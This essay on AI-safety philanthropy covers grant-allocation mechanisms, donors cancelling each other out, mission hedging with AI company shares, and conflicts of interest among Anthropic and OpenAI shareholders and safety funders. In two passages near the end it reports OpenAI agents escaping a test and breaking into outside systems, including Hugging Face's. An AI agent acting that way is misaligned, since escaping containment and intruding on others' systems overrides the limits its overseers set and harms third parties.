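The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the *S-process* to help its funders combine the opinions of advisers who disagree. Tallinn was the only funder in the 2025 round. Twelve advisers, known as recommenders, estimated how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, an amount that usually falls as the applicant gets more money. Tallinn made similar estimates for each recommender to show how much he wanted to defer to them. The software then simulated where the money would go, and everybody discussed and revised their numbers. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the round's total as $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected.

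According to the earlier *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everybody finds acceptable. This protects unusual projects, but, as in a community with many funders, one mistaken enthusiast can be enough to get a bad project funded.

The 2025 round had separate recommenders for a Main Track and two smaller tracks focused on freedom and fairness. It also included an artificial recommender based on the average of everybody's estimates. The table shows what four organisations got from each. None of them got anything from the Fairness Track.

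| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $402,000 | $355,000 | $21,000 | $777,000 |

Three people in the Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's money, while the average recommender gave it nothing. Tallinn would pay $1,392,000 of the $1,607,000 only to match gifts from other donors.

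The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank on the American right that promotes new technology, so it might seem to be on the opposite side from MIRI. But people who like innovation can still support some AI rules, and a grant for general support doesn't reveal what the money will do. Even if all $777,000 worked against a slowdown and was exactly as effective as the money on the other side, only about $1.55 million would cancel out, or 4.5% of the round. (This leaves out Tallinn's investments in AI companies.)

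The S-process has no step that automatically detects such a conflict. Suppose one recommender strongly favors a group that wants to slow AI down, another strongly favors a group that wants to speed it up, and Tallinn trusts both recommenders equally. Both groups get money, because each recommender scores applicants one at a time and has nowhere to record that a grant to the first group is worth less if the second also gets one.

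The recommenders may notice the conflict themselves. They discuss their evaluations and vote on which topics to talk about first, as Survival and Flourishing Fund explains, and Tallinn can change the amounts at the end. But the 2025 round included 89 grants, which gives 3,916 possible pairs to check. It would be easier to ask recommenders for their best guess at how far $1 million to each applicant would delay or speed up AI. Tallinn could then add up the two sides and see how much of his money would cancel out.

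### Many donors on one platform

Lightcone Commons opens a version of the S-process to a wider group of funders, who can join or leave at any time. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the biggest donors. Lightcone Commons has since decided on that round's grants.

Funders and evaluators each list the projects they would support in order of priority. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, which gives each less reason to wait for the other to fund it. Suppose one has a budget of $9 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while the other has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

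The platform makes it much easier to spot opposing grants. By default, all funders and evaluators can see the evaluators' priorities. Whenever a funder changes its budget or allocations, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everybody has approved their own final grants. The funder who wants a six-month delay would see that another funder was about to pay for ten, and the two could talk before either spent anything.

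But the software doesn't check for conflicts. Evaluators are told to distribute the money as if they were the only funder in the round, which means ignoring the spending that might cancel theirs. Nobody can block another funder's grant, which is probably necessary because Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to use the platform, but it means that two funders can knowingly pay for opposite campaigns. Fees add 5% to every grant, so a pair of opposing $1 million grants would cost them $2.1 million.

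Funders who try to offset each other could also keep changing their allocations indefinitely. Habryka thinks this is very unlikely, and says that if it happened he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round. Such a compromise could be a moral trade. If one funder ranks a slowdown campaign first, the other ranks a campaign against AI rules first, and both rank the same biosecurity laboratory second, they could agree to fund the laboratory instead of their first choices. They would have to arrange this themselves, and each would still have to believe that the other's first choice was sincere.

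## AI company shares that pay for safety and slowdown work

Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to the first Lightcone Commons round, were also among Anthropic's first investors. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so its shareholders can eventually sell their shares to fund AI safety or even campaigns against Anthropic.

An investor who holds AI company shares to pay for safety and slowdown work has backed both sides. But unlike a donor who makes two opposing grants and gets neither back, the investor may get back far more than they put in, possibly just when AI is advancing fastest.

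### What the company gets

A donor who buys $10 million of new Anthropic shares provides the company with as much money as a $10 million gift would, but can later sell the shares and fund a pause campaign. If the donor buys existing shares from another investor, that investor gets the $10 million and Anthropic gets nothing directly.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a total of nearly $120 billion, including some extra shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, and about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold. The offer price was $83 a share. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, but investors were by then trading with each other, so Anthropic received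 none of the money from those trades.

Even a donor who bought new shares in November probably made little difference, because somebody else would have bought them at almost the same price. A purchase can still help the company indirectly by pushing up the share price, which lets the company raise the same amount by selling fewer shares and makes the shares it gives its staff more valuable.

This indirect effect seems to be small. Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the evidence in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). When a company joins the S&P 500 index, many funds buy its shares, which can raise the price by up to 3%. One model of polluting companies suggests that environmentally minded investors can make a company clean up by leaving only if they start with at least 20% of the investment in it. For Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed,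 20% would be $300 billion. Davies and Van Wesep add in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (2015) that selling shares in protest affects the price only temporarily. If the protest lowers the price, the people who sold earn less than those who didn't, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Their investment was much more like a grant than a purchase on the stock market today, because they bought new shares in a new company that needed the money.

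Suppose an investor buys $10 million of new shares in an AI company, and the money brings AI forward by ten days. Years later, slowing AI is harder, and each million dollars buys only 0.05 days of delay. The investor then needs $200 million to undo the original speed-up. If the shares are worth $1 billion by then, they can fund 50 days of delay, for a net delay of 40 days. If they are worth $100 million, they can fund only five days, and AI still arrives five days sooner. Both results assume that nobody else would have supplied the first $10 million and that the investor spends all the proceeds on slowing AI.

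### Mission hedging

Roth Tran proposes that some foundations should buy more shares in a company that works against their mission than an ordinary investor would. This is *mission hedging*, investing in firms that prosper when a problem worsens, so that more money is available to fight it then. Roth Tran contrasts this with two common approaches. Some foundations sell the shares, while others ignore the conflict and invest wherever the returns look best, so that they have more to give away.

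In *Mission insurance* (2019), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Roth Tran used the example of an anti-smoking foundation that owns tobacco shares. If the tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses money that it no longer needs.

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its money, and then something unexpected happens that affects both the problem and the value of the shares. The foundation then spends everything it has on reducing the problem. Let V be the good that one more dollar does at that point, r the return on the objectionable shares and s the return on some other investment. Moving a dollar from the other investment to the objectionable shares changes the expected good by

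E[V] × E[r − s] + Cov(V, r − s)

The first term compares average returns. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the objectionable shares tend to do better than the alternative when money is most useful. Roth Tran splits the covariance into a market-wide part and a company-specific part. Investors normally try to get rid of company-specific risk by owning many different shares, but a foundation may want more of it if the company does well whenever the problem gets worse.

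The hedge therefore works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Suppose an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit. For the same money, it helps 10,000 people if there are a million smokers and 20,000 if there are two million. A dollar may also do more good because the damage grows faster than the problem. A species can lose a little of its habitat without much harm, but losing the last piece is a disaster.

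Roth Tran's full model adds three possible drawbacks to owning objectionable shares: donors may give less to the foundation, the purchase may help the company do harm, and the foundation's managers may dislike owning the shares. The first doesn't affect most American foundations, since 64% received no donations in 2011. But it could matter to Coefficient Giving now that it raises hundreds of millions of dollars from outside donors.

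### An example with fast and slow AI

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. Invested in ordinary shares, the money grows to $120 million in both cases. Invested in AI shares, it grows to $200 million if AI advances fast and shrinks to $40 million if AI advances slowly, which also averages $120 million. Each million dollars of safety work does three units of good in the fast case, when the danger is greater, and one unit in the slow case.

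| | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $120m, 360 units | $120m, 120 units | 240 |
| AI shares | $200m, 600 units | $40m, 40 units | 320 |

The AI shares do a third more good than ordinary shares with the same average amount of money. The whole gain of 80 units comes from the covariance. Ordinary shares would have to return 60% instead of 20% to do as well.

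The second $100 million spent on safety research probably does less good than the first, so the foundation shouldn't necessarily buy only AI shares. Suppose each doubling of its budget adds a fixed amount of good, which is three times as large if AI advances fast as if it advances slowly. The foundation then does best with 75% of its money in AI shares, which gives it $180 million in the fast case and $60 million in the slow one.

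The essay *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* is less favorable to hedging. It compares AI shares with the best investment a philanthropist could make without considering AI, a demanding standard. A donor who sells a single badly chosen share may gain a lot, but that gain comes from diversifying, not from the hedge. In the essay's model, hedging looks better if AI shares are especially volatile and closely follow AI progress, but most of the obvious changes to the model make hedging look worse.

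The comparison also depends on what the donor already owns. A founder of an AI company starts with almost all their wealth in its shares and has to decide how fast to sell. Under the example's assumptions, the founder would sell a quarter and keep the rest, leaving them far less diversified than most financial advisers would recommend.

### How the hedge can fail

The money may come too late. If the foundation can't use more than about 27% of its $200 million until the dangerous period is over, the AI shares do less good than ordinary shares, assuming it could sell the ordinary shares at any time. Early investors in a private company often have to wait years for a chance to sell. Anthropic's staff face a shorter wait. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The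 takeover of the internet that Amodei feared in September 2026 could come as early as March 2027, and by then charities would barely have had time to advertise the jobs the money would fund.

The investment may also make fast AI more likely. Suppose fast AI would do 10,000 units of harm if the foundation spent nothing. If buying the shares raises the chance of fast AI from 50% to 51%, the expected loss is about 94 units after counting the extra money the foundation would have, which is more than the hedge's gain of 80. Buying $100 million of existing Anthropic shares would raise the chance by far less than one percentage point. Funding a new frontier developer might raise it that much if the developer became one of the leaders.

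A successful slowdown could destroy the fund while there is still work to pay for. Roth Tran's tobacco foundation doesn't need money after the company has gone bankrupt, but during a pause in AI development, safety researchers would still need funding and governments would need ways to check that companies were keeping to the pause. Suppose a million dollars does three units of good during a slowdown and only one when AI is advancing too fast for anybody to keep up. The AI shares in the example would then do 160 units of good and the ordinary shares 240. A donor who thinks this situation is more likely should own assets that gain value when AI slows down, and might even bet against AI shares.

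Share prices can also move independently of AI progress. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but Nolan reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. AI progress certainly didn't slow by a comparable amount in that time. Interest rates, competition and investors' moods all affect the price, and a company can lose customers to a rival that is advancing faster. Shares in several AI companies and their suppliers would protect a donor against one company's bad luck, but not against a crash in the whole industry.

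### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna's early stake in Anthropic is now worth billions of dollars, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake's exact size isn't public. In early 2025 the couple moved the shares into a non-profit so they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

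On the day of the listing, the newspaper published a statement from Moskovitz. He said the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and the other frontier developers should slow down.

Moskovitz therefore presented the investment as a way to make a frontier developer safer, not as a hedge. That is closer to the reasoning behind the 2017 OpenAI grant. He also had a similar position at Anthropic, as a board observer who could attend meetings but not vote. He could consistently back a careful developer in 2021 and want it to slow down in 2026. But if he now thinks Anthropic is racing, the investment hasn't achieved what he says it was for, whatever the shares are worth.

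The stake could still work as a hedge by accident if the non-profit spends the proceeds on reducing the risks of AI, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which non-profit it is. Coefficient Giving has promised to donate the equity from its own AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. This gives up the hedge, because the extra money from fast AI progress would pay for bed nets instead of AI safety work. It isn't clear whether the promise also covers the couple's Anthropic shares.

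### Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. According to a Russian-language article, Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, and his investment in Anthropic has since made him a billionaire. The sizes of his stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic aren't public.

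Tallinn has said in interviews that he invested in AI companies partly to be close enough to raise safety concerns with the people running them, and partly to take the place of investors who didn't care about safety. If he is right that others would have supplied the money, his investment hardly sped AI up, and the profits went to someone who funds efforts to limit the pace of AI development. But the argument is weaker for the lead investor in a company's first round, whose name can persuade others to join. Tallinn himself expressed doubts in a 2023 interview, saying it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another frontier developer was also a form of proliferation.

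Neither man can do much as a shareholder to slow Anthropic down. Zinner explains that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so they would outvote someone who bought every ordinary share. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses the other four. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but have no general vote. An investor who wants to influence Anthropic has to rely on persuasion, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI.

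### The founders, the staff and two very large funds

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The figure fits the company's filing, which lists about 240 million shares for each of the seven (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), since 7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 is about $112 billion. If Anthropic's value fell to $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

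The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which may give money to non-profits or directly to groups of people. One possible use is helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. This should keep the company from using the fund for its own political ends, but it also means the fund can't pay anyone to lobby for a slowdown.

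The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. Campaign Legal Center uses a company value of nearly $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $260 billion.

| Owner | Shares | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their holdings, pledged to charity | $112 billion at the offer price |
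| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (planned) | 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion at the offer price |
| Anthropic's 5,300 employees | Combined holdings, not all for charity | $232 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130–260 billion |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit | Early Anthropic stake | Billions, exact size undisclosed |

The founders and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI got their shares for building the companies, and giving those shares to charity brings the companies no new capital. Anthropic's generous giving scheme, which added $3 for every $1 early employees donated, may still help it recruit people who care about doing good. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that charitable giving appears in the company's accounts as a non-cash expense. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a slightly smaller part of the company each time it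 hands out more shares.

No one knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and even less may go to slowing AI down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children. Charities that work on global poverty and wild animal welfare are also hoping for donations. If the founders give their wealth to causes like these, their gifts won't cancel anything their company does to speed AI up.

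The founders' pledge also gives them a charitable reason to protect Anthropic's share price. A 10% fall from the offer price would cut the pledge's value by about $11 billion, so a founder who cares only about charity has almost as much reason to worry about the price as one who wants the money for personal use. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its models safe, regardless of business pressure.

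The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem but more power to act. It appoints OpenAI's board, so it could try to slow the company down without making any grants. If this cut OpenAI's value by 40%, the foundation would lose at least $52 billion. The slowdown might be well worth that loss for humanity, but the directors would have to justify it to the charities that were expecting the money.

### "Sell the shares"

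Some people who worry about AI think that safety donors should sell their AI shares, much as climate campaigners want foundations to sell oil shares, mainly because owning the shares can distort the owner's judgement. Somebody who expects to give away $1 billion may keep putting off the sale, or find it easy to believe that a pause in AI development is impossible. Moving the shares into a charitable fund removes the personal profit, but the donor may still enjoy being an important philanthropist, which could also bias their judgement.

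Selling AI shares costs a donor a lot if AI advances fast. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would have grown ten times as much as the overall market. A donor who had sold would be relatively poor in the situation that mission hedging is meant for. The sale also wouldn't take money from the companies, since somebody else would own the shares.

Moskovitz's statement is some evidence that owners can resist the temptation. He called for every frontier developer to slow down on the same day that investors were deciding what his old stake was worth. A large grant to a pause campaign would be a more convincing test, because it costs more than a public statement. A donor could also reduce the conflict by setting a timetable in advance for selling the shares, or by letting people with no financial interest in them choose the AI grants.

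The objection is strongest against investors who gave AI companies new money early and then decide how much of the profit goes to slowing AI. When someone buys $10,000 of listed shares from another shareholder, the objection is little more than a concern about bad publicity.

### "The warnings make them rich"

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that AI money is paying for a campaign to slow AI down. The commentator Kevin Bass argues that AI wealth and AI warnings reinforce each other. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the student newspaper *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) accuses *effective altruists* of a premeditated effort to win support for a government slowdown. Effective altruists are members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

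Wang's main example is the July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier developers. A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems, 1,300 people signed the letter. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. Wang traces their leaders' former jobs and political donations, and lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode AI's supporters.

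Tallinn owns Anthropic shares and pays for grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some wealth from AI may well support people who campaign for AI rules. Anthropic also openly funds Public First. But shared funders and past jobs don't show that anyone planned the campaign before the incident, or that the letter's signers didn't mean it. The non-profits' help with the letter was public.

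Wang's link between Steven Adler and the network is particularly weak. The article places Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, in the network partly because he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. He also gave to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic funds. But Adler criticised Anthropic so harshly in his comments to Nolan that he would be an odd choice to promote its shares.

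Warnings could in principle make AI shares more valuable. A company that says its product might transform or destroy the world is also saying that the product is powerful, and large companies can afford to follow rules that might ruin small ones. But warnings also make a strict slowdown more likely. Suppose they raise a company's value by 5% but add ten percentage points to the chance of a law that would halve it. The expected value is then 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 of the original, so the owners gain nothing. A company may well profit from calling for paperwork that only its rivals will struggle with, though probably not from calling for everyone to stop.

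### When safety salaries depend on the share price

Safety groups may come to depend on the success of the companies they are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan points out that this depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. OpenAI has delayed its listing, so much of the money may arrive later than charities hope.

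Suppose a safety group gets 60% of its income from donors whose giving rises and falls in proportion to the price of AI shares. If the shares lose half their value, the group loses 30% of its income and may have to lay off researchers it spent years training. This matters less if the shares fell because AI progress had stalled. But if they fell because of high interest rates, the group would shrink while the danger kept growing. A crash might also make people who had warned about powerful AI look foolish, which would make it harder to replace the lost income.

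Effective altruists have already lost one of their biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that the movement has learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several funders doesn't help much if they all own shares in the same company, because a crash in its share price could stop all their grants at once.

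The money can also compromise a group's independence even when nobody intends it to. Redwood's main funder gets most of its money from a couple who put an early stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, into a non-profit. A damaging report about OpenAI could raise the value of that stake. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's investigation, but OpenAI's defenders would surely bring it up if they disliked the findings.

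Funders can fix part of the problem quite easily. When they promise a group $36 million over several years, they can sell enough shares that day to cover all of it. The group's salaries are then safe from a crash, and the funders can keep their remaining shares as a hedge to pay for new work if AI speeds up.
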